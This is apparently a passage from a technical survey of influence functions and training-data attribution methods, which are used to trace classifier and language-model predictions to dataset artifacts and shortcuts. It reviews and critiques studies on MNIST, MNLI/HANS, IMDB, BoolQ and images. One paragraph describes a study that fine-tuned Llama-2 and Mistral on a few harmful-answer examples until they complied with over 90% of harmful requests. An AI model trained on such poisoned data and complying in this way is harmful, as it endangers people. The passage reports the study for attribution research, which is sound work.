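Influence functions can miss shortcuts because examples with small gradients get small influence scores, and a model usually fits the examples that contain a strong shortcut very well. Suppose we fit $y=\theta x$ to 1,000 points that are all at (1,1). The best fit is $\theta=1$, so every gradient and every influence score is zero. These scores are correct because deleting any one point would not change $\theta$, but they don't show that the points together determine it. Leave-one-out retraining also misses artifacts that many examples share.

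Influence functions are more useful when only a few examples contain the artifact. Koh and Liang showed this with a logistic regression predicting whether diabetic patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children in the data, three had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, they computed the influence of each of the roughly 20,000 training patients. The four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The model's weights were less informative, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the feature for being a child. Counting labels would not have revealed the problem either, since three returns among four children is only one standard deviation above half.

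### Damping and the iterative inverse

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. If the curvature in some direction is zero, $H$ has no inverse, and if it is negative, $\hat\theta$ isn't a minimum. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$ for some small positive $\lambda$.

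The formula divides by the curvature in each direction, so flat directions can dominate the result. Damping limits this by adding a constant $\lambda$ to each curvature, which has the same effect as adding a penalty of $\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ for moving away from the trained parameters. With Koh and Liang's $\lambda$ of 0.01, the multiplier for a direction with curvature 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to 99, while the multiplier for a direction with curvature 1 hardly changes. Damping can therefore change which examples rank highest.

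Size is the other obstacle. With 100 million parameters, $H$ has $10^{16}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid computing it by first finding

$$s=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_{test},\hat\theta)$$

and then multiplying $s$ by each training example's gradient. They need only one $s$ per test input, and they can find it using products of $H$ with a vector, each of which takes about as long as computing a gradient. A standard method called conjugate gradients does this accurately, but each step goes through all the training data. A faster algorithm, LiSSA, starts with $s_0=v$, where $v$ is the test gradient, and repeats

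$$s_j=v+(I-H_j)s_{j-1}$$

where $H_j$ is the damped Hessian for one random training example or a small batch. On average this adds up $v+(I-H)v+(I-H)^2v+\dots$, which approaches $H^{-1}v$ if every curvature lies between 0 and 1. To meet the upper limit, one scales the loss down first. In the small example, $H=2$. Scaling it down by a factor of 4 gives 0.5, and starting from $v=1$, the steps give 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on toward 2. Dividing by 4 again gives 0.5, which is $1/H$. With a negative curvature the sum would grow without limit, so this method needs damping too.

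### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Koh and Liang tested the estimates on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, their correlation with the retraining results was 0.86 over the 100 most influential training images.

Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the estimates with retraining for networks of different sizes. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation over the top 40 training images was 0.87 for Koh and Liang's small network and 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. Without weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, the small network's correlation fell to 0.35, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs,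 some networks had higher correlations without it.

On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 between influence estimates and retraining results for both test images. But the retraining results were unreliable. Two more passes through the full training set, with nothing deleted, changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. Deleting one of 1.2 million training images is very unlikely to change the loss by more than that.

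Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain much of the mismatch by separating it into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from the one that training first reached, while the formula looks only at the area around the trained parameters.
- Damping penalizes moving away from those parameters.
- If training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished learning.
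- The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- LiSSA and similar algorithms only approximate the inverse.

Across image, language and tabular tasks, the last two parts were much smaller than the first three for most of the neural networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of something other than retraining. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $\theta^s$ are the trained parameters, possibly before convergence, the PBRF for deleting $z$ is

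$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

where $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the model's output for training input $x_i$ and $D_i$ measures how far that output has moved from the trained model's. Minimizing this makes the model worse on $z$ while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. The table shows how the estimated changes in test loss correlate with each target on MNIST:

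| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training images for each network, one at a time. With 20 points, correlations of up to about 0.44 in either direction are consistent with no relationship, so most of their retraining correlations are hard to distinguish from zero. They also chose the images at random, whereas Koh and Liang tested the most influential ones. Basu and colleagues found that, for the small network with weight decay, the estimates were good for the top training images and much worse for images with low scores. This pattern suits a search for artifacts, which uses only the top-scoring images.

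The high correlations with the PBRF are less impressive given that Bae and colleagues built damping, early stopping and the starting point into its definition. They show that the approximation works, but not that the PBRF is the quantity a researcher needs. The PBRF may be suitable for explaining an already trained model, and Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for finding influential or mislabeled examples. For someone who plans to delete the flagged examples and retrain, the estimates are often poor predictors of the effect. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also re-examines the fragility experiments and how researchers validate the estimates.

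### Word overlap and negation in influential examples

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, used influence functions to look for artifacts in text. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, and MNLI pairs as entailment or non-entailment ("neutral" or "contradiction"). To save computing time, they trained each classifier on 10,000 examples and updated only the output layer and the last four of BERT's 12 layers. The film-review classifier was 89.6% accurate and the MNLI classifier was 84.6% accurate.

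Even so, scoring the 10,000 examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a graphics card. At that rate, scoring the full MNLI training set would take more than six hours per test input. Han and colleagues set the damping to 0.003 so that LiSSA would converge in a reasonable time, although damping can affect the ranking.

They checked the scores by retraining. For each test input, they deleted 1,000 training examples, or 10%, and measured how the model's confidence in its original prediction changed. The test inputs were 50 film-review sentences and 30 HANS pairs, one from each of its subcategories. These are the average changes in percentage points over five random seeds:

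| Deleted examples | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most helpful | −6.00 (±1.12) | −11.62 (±2.09) |
| Most harmful | +0.17 (±0.50) | +2.01 (±1.44) |
| Least influential | −1.30 (±0.54) | +1.01 (±0.97) |
| Random | −1.67 (±0.54) | +0.13 (±1.07) |

Deleting the most helpful examples clearly lowered confidence. The evidence for the harmful examples is weaker, especially on inference, where the difference from random deletion is small compared with the uncertainty. Deleting 1,000 examples at once helps because the effect of any single example may be too small to measure. But if most of the helpful examples have the predicted label, deleting them makes that label rarer, which could lower confidence by itself. A fairer comparison would delete 1,000 random examples with the same mix of labels.

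Han and colleagues also compared influence scores with gradient-times-input scores. They deleted one word from the test input and measured what share of the ten most influential training examples stayed the same. For sentiment, 65% stayed when they deleted the word that most supported the prediction, compared with 84% for a word with a middling score, as expected if the two methods agree. For inference, deleting the word that counted most against the prediction changed the list more (33% stayed) than deleting the most supportive word (46%). Han and colleagues suspect that scores for single words suit sentiment better than inference, which depends on how words in the two sentences relate.

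The classifier correctly predicted entailment for the HANS pair "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager." Two of the most helpful training examples for this prediction were "Because you're having fun" paired with itself and "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price." Neither is related to the test pair in subject matter, but in both the paired sentences share many words, which suggests that the classifier relied on word overlap.

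To measure this, Han and colleagues computed each training example's word overlap $o_i$, the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, and its influence score $s_i$ in standard deviations from the mean. They then fitted a quadratic curve, which has the form

$$o_i\approx a\,s_i^2+b\,s_i+c$$

A positive $a$ means that overlap is more common at both extremes, among the most helpful and the most harmful examples. They wanted to include both because a shortcut can push a prediction either way. If $a=3.3\times10^{-3}$, the squared term adds about 33 percentage points of overlap for an example ten standard deviations from the mean. Han and colleagues repeated the calculation for negation, using HANS pairs whose correct label is entailment and then negating each hypothesis. For example, "The lawyers saw the professor" became "The lawyers did not see the professor." The table gives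 the average values of $a$:

| Test inputs | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, predicted entailment | $3.28\times10^{-3}$ | |
| HANS, predicted non-entailment | $3.30\times10^{-3}$ | |
| 50 natural MNLI examples | $0.65\times10^{-3}$ | |
| HANS entailments, original | $3.05\times10^{-3}$ | $-1.13\times10^{-3}$ |
| HANS entailments, negated | $0.53\times10^{-3}$ | $0.27\times10^{-3}$ |

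Han and colleagues conclude that the model relies less on overlap for natural examples than for HANS examples, and that overlap and negation compete when both are present. But the coefficient may partly measure how similar the training examples are to the test input. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so training pairs with high overlap resemble HANS pairs whether or not the model treats overlap as evidence of entailment. The coefficient was nearly the same for both predicted labels, so it doesn't show when the model followed the shortcut and when it didn't.

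The negation experiment has a similar problem, because negating the hypothesis also reduces its word overlap with the premise. In the example about the lawyers, the premise contains all the words of the original hypothesis but only four of the seven words in the negated version. Some of the fall in the overlap coefficient may come from this change in the test input.

Han and colleagues tested two artifacts that earlier researchers had named. Computing the coefficient requires choosing a feature first, so it can't reveal unknown artifacts on its own. One could calculate it for every word in the vocabulary, or score the tokens inside the influential examples, as the next section describes.

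They also warn that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. The examples may be influential for another reason and happen to share the feature. Finding the artifact there is necessary only if the scores are accurate and the artifact isn't spread over thousands of examples that each have little effect.

### Cheaper substitutes

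Running the ten-minute calculation for 1,000 test inputs would take a week, so people often use faster methods. They differ in what they estimate as well as in cost:

| Method | Main cost | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | One inverse-Hessian calculation per test input and one gradient per training example | The effect of giving an example slightly less weight |
| Relative influence | Also an inverse-Hessian calculation per training example | The effect on this prediction relative to the effect on the whole model |
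| Gradient tracing | One gradient per training example for each saved copy of the model | How much training on the example changed the test loss |
| Embedding similarity | One run of the model per example, without gradients | How alike two inputs are to the model |
| Random projection | One compressed gradient per training example, then quick comparisons | An approximation of the influence function |

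Relative influence, which Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite proposed in 2020, divides an example's influence by the size of the change that the example makes to all the parameters. This keeps outliers with large gradients from filling the top of every ranking. It also gives more weight to examples that the model fits well, which may include those with a shortcut. Relative influence takes more computation than an ordinary influence function unless one approximates it.

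Gradient tracing, or TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the training process and doesn't use the Hessian. For saved copies of the model with parameters $\theta_t$ and learning rates $\eta_t$, the score is

$$\sum_t\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{test},\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Each term estimates how much a training step on $z$ reduced the loss on the test input. A simpler version uses only the final model.

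Leaving out the Hessian can change the results considerably. Koh and Liang tested this on a logistic regression that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7. Without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every other image appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images have a positive dot product. With the Hessian, many images with the same label turned out to be harmful.

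Embedding similarity compares the model's internal representations of two inputs. It ignores the training label, and a similar example may have had little effect on the model. Dissimilar examples can also have a large effect. Koh and Liang trained a network to tell dogs from fish, and some of the most helpful training images for recognizing a fish were dogs.

Random projection reduces the storage that gradients need. A gradient with 100 million numbers takes up about 400 megabytes, so 10,000 of them take up 4 terabytes. Multiplying each gradient by a random matrix can shrink it to, say, 4,096 numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. All 10,000 then take up about 160 megabytes. TRAK (2023) and TrackStar (2025) both use random projection. TrackStar also estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together.

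K-FAC, another approximation, simplifies the Hessian one layer at a time. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, and its full Hessian has about 348 billion entries. K-FAC replaces this Hessian with two 768 by 768 matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Together they have about 1.2 million entries, and they are easy to invert.

### Large language models

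Until 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image classifiers with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using a refinement of K-FAC. This method's estimates were about as good as those of much slower iterative methods. Reading the influential texts suggested that many resembled the model's output more in surface features than in meaning, and that the connections were more abstract in larger models.

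Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) answered no to the question in their title, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama-2 7b and Mistral 7b on datasets where they expected certain examples to be responsible for the output. One dataset had 20 examples that answered harmful requests and 230 harmless examples. After fine-tuning, the models complied with over 90% of new harmful requests. For Llama-2, two influence methods ranked a harmful training example first less than 1% of the time and a third method did so 7.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for embedding similarity. Influence methods also did worse than similarity at matching sentences by emotion, though both did well on arithmetic problems.

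Li and colleagues defined the right answer as an example from the same category, which favored a method that looks for similar examples. They partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on only the examples that each method selected. The examples chosen by similarity produced the better models on the emotion data and a grammar task.

The Llama-2 result is also too low to be random error. Harmful examples made up 8% of the data, so a random ranking would put one first 8% of the time. A few harmless examples with very large gradients may have come first for nearly every request. Li and colleagues' formula doesn't adjust for gradient size, though some later methods do.

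Influence functions may fail for three reasons: errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training has converged, and a weak link between parameters and behavior. The matrix $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ can be close to $I/\lambda$, which reduces an influence function to a product of gradients. The formula for the error in this approximation is accurate only if the damping is much larger than the curvature, but influence methods with and without a Hessian often gave similar results.

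To study how parameter changes relate to behavior, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data. Both moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This doesn't refute influence functions, because they also take the direction of the change into account by multiplying the parameter change by the gradient of the test loss.

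In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a test with a better-established right answer. They trained small GPT-2-type models twice, once on a full text collection and once on the same collection without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which is evidence that the removed sentences were responsible for the full model's correct answers. Then they searched a sample of at least 5 million training sentences for the ten most influential and counted how many contained the pattern or fact.

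For sentences like "There are few cars," up to 86% of the top ten training examples contained the pattern. The figure was at most 51% for question word order and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, at most 35% for facts, and at most 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself." K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and multiplying gradients without a Hessian did worst. BM25, a standard keyword search that needs no model, found the reflexives 100% of the time but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests.

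A model can depend on a pattern that most of its top influential examples lack. Many of the examples without the pattern were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "himself" after "The boy hurt." For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France," two-thirds of the top sentences for the model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names. Someone searching a list like this for artifacts might identify a related pattern instead of the one the model uses.

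These figures come from comparing each test sentence with an incorrect version and ranking training sentences by the difference in influence. For reflexives and words like "anymore," the ranking worked much worse when it used only the correct sentence. Someone searching for unknown artifacts usually has no such pair, because writing the incorrect sentence requires knowing what to change. Sindlinger and colleagues note that they trained each model with a single random seed and that their largest dataset had 5.6 billion tokens, so the results may differ for larger models.

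Tests on larger models have also had mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters by Ruis and colleagues (2025), in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples. It also compares deleting influential examples with rewriting them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one family of methods may give an incomplete picture.

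Retraining remains the most direct check on attributions, but it takes a lot of compute even for research models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, reports that validating its attributions this way took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

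## Finding the influential words inside influential examples

Influence functions return whole training examples, so someone still has to work out what they have in common. With film reviews, that can mean comparing ten texts of several hundred words each without knowing whether to look for a word, a tone or a punctuation mark. The examples may also have little to do with the prediction being explained. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) reports that the same two training examples were the most influential for almost every test sentence.

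Pezeshkpour and colleagues proposed training-feature attribution, which scores the words inside influential examples. They imagine a classifier that has learned to associate exclamation marks with toxic comments and so labels "yo! that's sick" as toxic. An influence function might return the training example "shut up!", and most readers would assume that the words made it influential, but training-feature attribution could highlight the exclamation mark.

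### Scoring the words of a training example

The influence of a training example $z_i$ on a test input is, up to a constant, $I=s^\top\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)$, where $s$ is the inverse Hessian times the test input's gradient. This number depends on the text of the training example, so one can take its gradient with respect to the embedding $e_{ij}$ of token $j$ in that text:

$$\nabla_{e_{ij}}I=\nabla_{e_{ij}}\big[s^\top\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)\big]$$

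The result estimates how much the example's influence would change if the token changed slightly and the trained model stayed the same. Koh and Liang had already derived this gradient, but they used it to alter training images so that a model would make mistakes.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues average the numbers in each token's gradient to get one score per token. Unlike Gradient L2, this score can be negative. But large positive and negative numbers can cancel, so a token that strongly affects the influence may score near zero.

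A token can matter even if the test input doesn't contain it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, adapted the method to images and explain it with a ridge regression, which is a least-squares fit with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Its prediction for a test input $x_*$ splits exactly into one term for each feature $k$ of each training example $i$:

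$$f(x_*)=\sum_i y_i\sum_k x_{ik}\,(Ax_*)_k,\qquad A=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $X$ is the table of all the training values $x_{ik}$. Suppose 100 training photographs with target $y=1$ each contain a sheep (feature 1) and a red patch (feature 2), and let $\lambda=1$. Because the two features always appear together, the regression can't separate their effects and gives each a weight of about 0.498. A new photograph with both features scores 0.995, and one with the sheep but no patch scores 0.498. For the photograph without the patch, each training photograph contributes +0.5025 through the sheep and −0.4975 through the patch.

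Gradient times input would give the patch a score of zero, because the test photograph has no patch. The decomposition gives it a large negative score, which makes sense because the patch reduced the model's weight for the sheep. Without patches in the training photographs, that weight would have been 0.99.

### From token scores to candidates

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a validation set, either an ordinary held-out sample or a small set of deliberately difficult inputs.
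2. For each input of interest, rank the training examples by influence and keep the two ends of the ranking, such as the top and bottom 10%.
3. Score the tokens in those examples.
4. Combine the scores into a list of candidates.
5. Edit inputs that contain a candidate and see whether the predictions change.

For single words, Pezeshkpour and colleagues combine the scores by counting the examples in which each token scores highest. This doesn't work for patterns such as word overlap, so they display those examples as heatmaps and rely on a person to spot the pattern.

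They also tried a variant that skips the token scores. It trains a logistic regression on word counts alone to separate the most influential examples from the least influential ones, and takes the words with the largest weights as candidates. This works with any way of ranking the examples, but it ignores word order and may pick out words that merely indicate the label. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* notes that the most helpful examples tend to have the same label as the test input and the most harmful ones the opposite label. Separating the two groups is then partly the same task as separating positive reviews from negative ones, so "terrible" would be as useful to the regression as "2/10."

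### Tests on ratings and word overlap

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the methods on two artifacts that earlier researchers had reported. For the first, they fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and picked 100 test reviews that contain a rating in the text. The model's prediction changed for 9% of these reviews when they deleted the rating, 34% when they replaced it with 10 minus the rating, and 38% when they replaced it with a 1 in positive reviews and a 10 in negative ones, so the model uses ratings. Each method then produced five tokens per review and succeeded if at least one was a number from 1 to 10.

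The second artifact was word overlap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 MNLI pairs and examined HANS pairs that it wrongly labeled as entailment. Feature attribution on these HANS pairs is little help because every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise, so any highlighted hypothesis word would be an overlapping one. The two sentences in an ordinary training pair share only some of their words, so a method succeeded if its highest-scoring token in the training pair occurred in both sentences.

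| Method | Rating among the top five tokens (IMDB) | Top token in both sentences (HANS) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient | 64% | |
| Integrated gradients | 78% | |
| Relative influence | 0% | 32.0% |
| Embedding similarity + gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
| Embedding similarity + integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Embedding similarity + word-count regression | 99% | |
| Relative influence + gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
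| Relative influence + integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Relative influence + word-count regression | 48% | |

PMI scored 20% on IMDB, but this isn't comparable with the other methods' scores. PMI gives one list for the whole training set, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported the share of its top five tokens that were ratings, which was one in five. Under the rule for the other methods, the same list would have counted as a success on all 100 reviews. The z-test of Gardner and colleagues scored 0%, although its top ten tokens included ratings. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that the attribution methods also had the advantage of a test set in which every review contained the artifact.

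The combinations ranged from 48% to 99%, and no component was consistently better. Integrated gradients did better than plain gradients on the test reviews themselves, but worse on training reviews under either ranking. The word-count regression was the best choice with embedding similarity and the worst with relative influence. The six combinations averaged 77%, about the same as integrated gradients achieved without any training examples. Someone searching for an unknown artifact wouldn't know which combination to choose. The HANS results don't help with the choice, because relative influence with gradients was almost perfect on IMDB but scored lowest of the four combinations on HANS.

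The high scores for embedding similarity may be partly circular. A test review with a rating may resemble training reviews with ratings, whether or not those reviews affected the prediction. HANS pairs may also resemble training pairs with high overlap, where even a random token would often occur in both sentences. Testing similarity without token scores would show how much the token scores add, but the HANS comparison includes such a test only for relative influence. Adding token scores to relative influence raised the success rate from 32.0% to between 37.9% and 39.5%.

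A method can also succeed when the rating didn't decide the prediction. Relative influence with gradients listed a rating for 98 of the 100 reviews, but even the most drastic edit changed only 38 predictions. The list is better evidence of what the model has learned in general than of why it labeled a particular review the way it did.

### Tweets and yes/no questions

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then looked for artifacts that nobody had reported. Their first dataset was DWMW17, which has about 25,000 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Earlier researchers had found that toxicity classifiers give higher scores to tweets in African-American Vernacular English, and Pezeshkpour's team wanted to find out why.

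Reading the influential training tweets revealed nothing unusual to them. They then ranked tokens over the misclassified tweets, leaving out words from a hate-speech lexicon, and masked the top tokens to see how often the prediction changed:

| Token | Feature attribution | Training-feature attribution | Predictions changed by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | | Yes | 33.3% |
| you | Yes | Yes | 13.6% |
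| the | Yes | | 12.7% |
| is | | Yes | 12.5% |
| . | Yes | | 12.1% |
| : | Yes | | 11.1% |
| @ | Yes | Yes | 10.5% |
| ! | | Yes | 7.6% |
| & | Yes | | 7.1% |
| trash | | Yes | 5.0% |
| Random token | | | 1.8% |

All ten tokens affected predictions more than a random token did. The figure for "white" is hard to interpret because the percentages come without counts, so a third could mean 2 of 6 tweets or 20 of 60. Excluding "white," the tokens from training-feature attribution average 9.8%, compared with 11.2% for those from feature attribution, so the hybrid method has no clear advantage here. PMI and the z-test also ranked "is," "trash," "the" and the period highly.

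Some of these tokens may be legitimate cues. "White trash" is an insult, and abusive tweets often address someone as "you." The periods and colons are more plausible artifacts. But masking them doesn't show that they cause the bias against African-American English. Showing that would require comparing the effect of masking on tweets in different dialects.

The second dataset was BoolQ, where the classifier reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a yes/no question about it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that the training examples that most influenced the classifier's mistakes often had the same question pattern as the test question. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?" the top example was "Is thai basil the same as sweet basil?" For each test question containing "same," they then ran the word-count regression on the 10 most and 10 least influential examples. For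 half of these questions, "same" had one of the ten largest weights.

To check whether the pattern mattered, they rewrote the questions. Rewording "Is X the same as Y?" as "Is X and Y the same?" should never change the answer, but it did 10% of the time. Rewording it as "Is X different from Y?" should always reverse the answer, but it did only 23% of the time.

This is a real fault in the model, but the question pattern doesn't correlate with either answer. It therefore isn't an artifact by the definition Pezeshkpour and colleagues use, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The rewriting test doesn't clearly show that the pattern is to blame either. A model that answered mostly from the passage would also keep its answer when "the same as" in the question became "different from."

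### Can people use the highlighted words?

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also ran a small user study with artifacts planted in three versions of IMDB training reviews. In one version, they inserted neutral adjectives such as "cinematic" into positive reviews. In another, they replaced the names in positive reviews with six common first names. In the third, they left male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. In the test reviews, these words did not reliably predict the label.

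Nine graduate students who worked on language processing or machine learning each did three tasks, with a different method and type of planted word each time. For each task, they saw the method's output for 10 misclassified reviews and tried to identify the planted words and the label that went with them. They could also type in their own text and see what the model predicted. These are the averages:

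| Method | Accuracy at finding the planted words | Matched with the right label | Queries to the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative influence | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Relative influence + gradient | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who had only the list of examples from relative influence gave up early, which supports the complaint about bare lists. The difference between the other two methods is much less certain. The gap is 15 percentage points, and with nine tasks per method, one student can move an average by 11. The students also made 29% more queries with the combination than with integrated gradients, perhaps because the highlighted words gave them more ideas to test, and the extra queries could account for some of the gap.

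The task was easier than a real search because the students knew to look for individual words associated with positive or negative reviews. Counting words by label would probably have found the planted adjectives immediately. If half of the 5,000 training reviews are positive, each of the six adjectives gains roughly 400 occurrences in positive reviews, in addition to about 100 split evenly between positive and negative ones. About 90% of its occurrences are then in positive reviews, which gives a $z$ of about 18. Pezeshkpour and colleagues left label statistics out of the study because its purpose was to explain particular errors. Counting would be a better first step for someone who only wants to know what is wrong with the training data.

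### Choosing the examples differently

Training-feature attribution can only highlight words in the examples that it retrieves. Bacha and George got disappointing results with influence functions, which they attribute to a familiar problem: outliers and mislabeled images can come out on top for many different test images. They used the cosine of the angle between the two gradients instead:

$$S(z_{test},z_i)=\frac{\nabla L(z_{test})\cdot\nabla L(z_i)}{\lVert\nabla L(z_{test})\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z_i)\rVert}$$

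Like relative influence, this gives less weight to outliers and more to examples that the model fits well.

Bacha and George checked the resulting heatmaps on CIFAR-10. They paired each of 50 test images with the 20 most helpful images from a held-out pool, kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each helpful image and trained the network on it for one more step. When they kept 20% of the pixels, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, compared with a rise of 0.083 for a random 20%. At 70%, the difference from random pixels was no longer statistically clear. The heatmaps therefore identify pixels that matter for a single training step. This is weaker evidence about which pixels mattered over the whole of training, because the score is based on what a small training step would do.

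*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) shortens the list of influential examples by replacing a network's last layer with a support vector machine, which depends only on the training examples at or near its decision boundary. All other examples get a score of exactly zero. The method's heatmaps mark features in both the test image and the training image. A short list is easier to read, but it may omit the examples that the classifier fits most easily, including those with a strong shortcut.

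*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of training examples together, by how much more uncertain the model would be about the test input if the whole set were missing. Near-duplicates add little to the score, so the method favors varied examples, which could help a reader see what they have in common. Because the score is based on reducing uncertainty, a noisy label doesn't raise it, which should keep out some of the outliers.

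### Does the validation set have to contain the artifact?

The biggest weakness of training-feature attribution is the choice of validation set. All the IMDB test reviews contained ratings, and all the HANS pairs had complete word overlap. Anyone who could assemble such a set would already suspect the artifact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that annotators could build sets of challenging inputs interactively, but they leave that for future work. They also argue that the method can reveal a pattern in the training data even if the test input lacks it.

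Bacha and George demonstrated this with photographs of sheep and cows. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training images of sheep and left the validation and test images unchanged. The network then often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square. In another test, the square received more importance as they added it to a larger share of the images.

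So the validation set needs inputs for which the correlation fails, but it doesn't have to contain the artifact. In this experiment, the unaltered photographs were such inputs. Validation images from the same source as the training images would also have had the red squares, so there would have been no such errors to investigate.

An ordinary held-out sample can be enough to find an artifact if its correlation with the label has exceptions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found their candidates in the tweets by looking at errors in a random sample. This is less likely to work for the strongest artifacts because they have the fewest exceptions.

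### Comparing two ways of training a model

Another approach is to compare two models trained on the same data and look for features that only one of them uses. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, do this by comparing which training examples each model depends on. They begin with a datamodel for every test input. To compute one, they train many models on random subsets of the training set, record each model's output for the test input, and fit a linear regression that predicts this output from the subset:

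$$f(x,S')\approx\theta_x\cdot\mathbf 1_{S'}$$

The list $\mathbf 1_{S'}$ has a 1 for each training example in the subset $S'$ and a 0 for the rest. The fitted weights $\theta_x$ therefore measure how much each training example matters for the test input $x$.

Shah and colleagues compute these weights for both training methods and scale each list to length 1. From the first method's weights, they subtract the part that points in the same direction as the second's:

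$$\theta^{(1\setminus2)}=\theta^{(1)}-\big(\theta^{(1)}\cdot\theta^{(2)}\big)\,\theta^{(2)}$$

Suppose there are only two training examples, with weights $(0.8, 0.6)$ for the first method and $(1, 0)$ for the second. The remainder is $(0, 0.6)$, because only the first method uses the second example. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of training examples that account for most of the variation in these remainders. For each combination, Shah and colleagues collect the test inputs whose remainders match it best. A person guesses what these inputs have in common, then adds the suspected feature to other inputs to see whether it affects the two kinds of model differently.

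In one comparison, Shah and colleagues trained animal classifiers with and without data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the training images). One group of images showed spiders on webs. Laying a faint web over images raised average confidence in "spider" by 11 percentage points for models trained with augmentation and by 1 point for those trained without it. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 13 and 15 points for the models with augmentation.) The models with augmentation relied more on webs but were also more accurate overall, at 89% compared with 81%.

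In another comparison, pretraining on ImageNet removed one shortcut and introduced another in classifiers trained to tell land birds from water birds. Adding a yellow square raised the confidence in "land bird" by 12 points for models trained from scratch, but lowered it for pretrained models. Adding a human face raised it by up to 4 points for the pretrained models and had no significant effect on the others.

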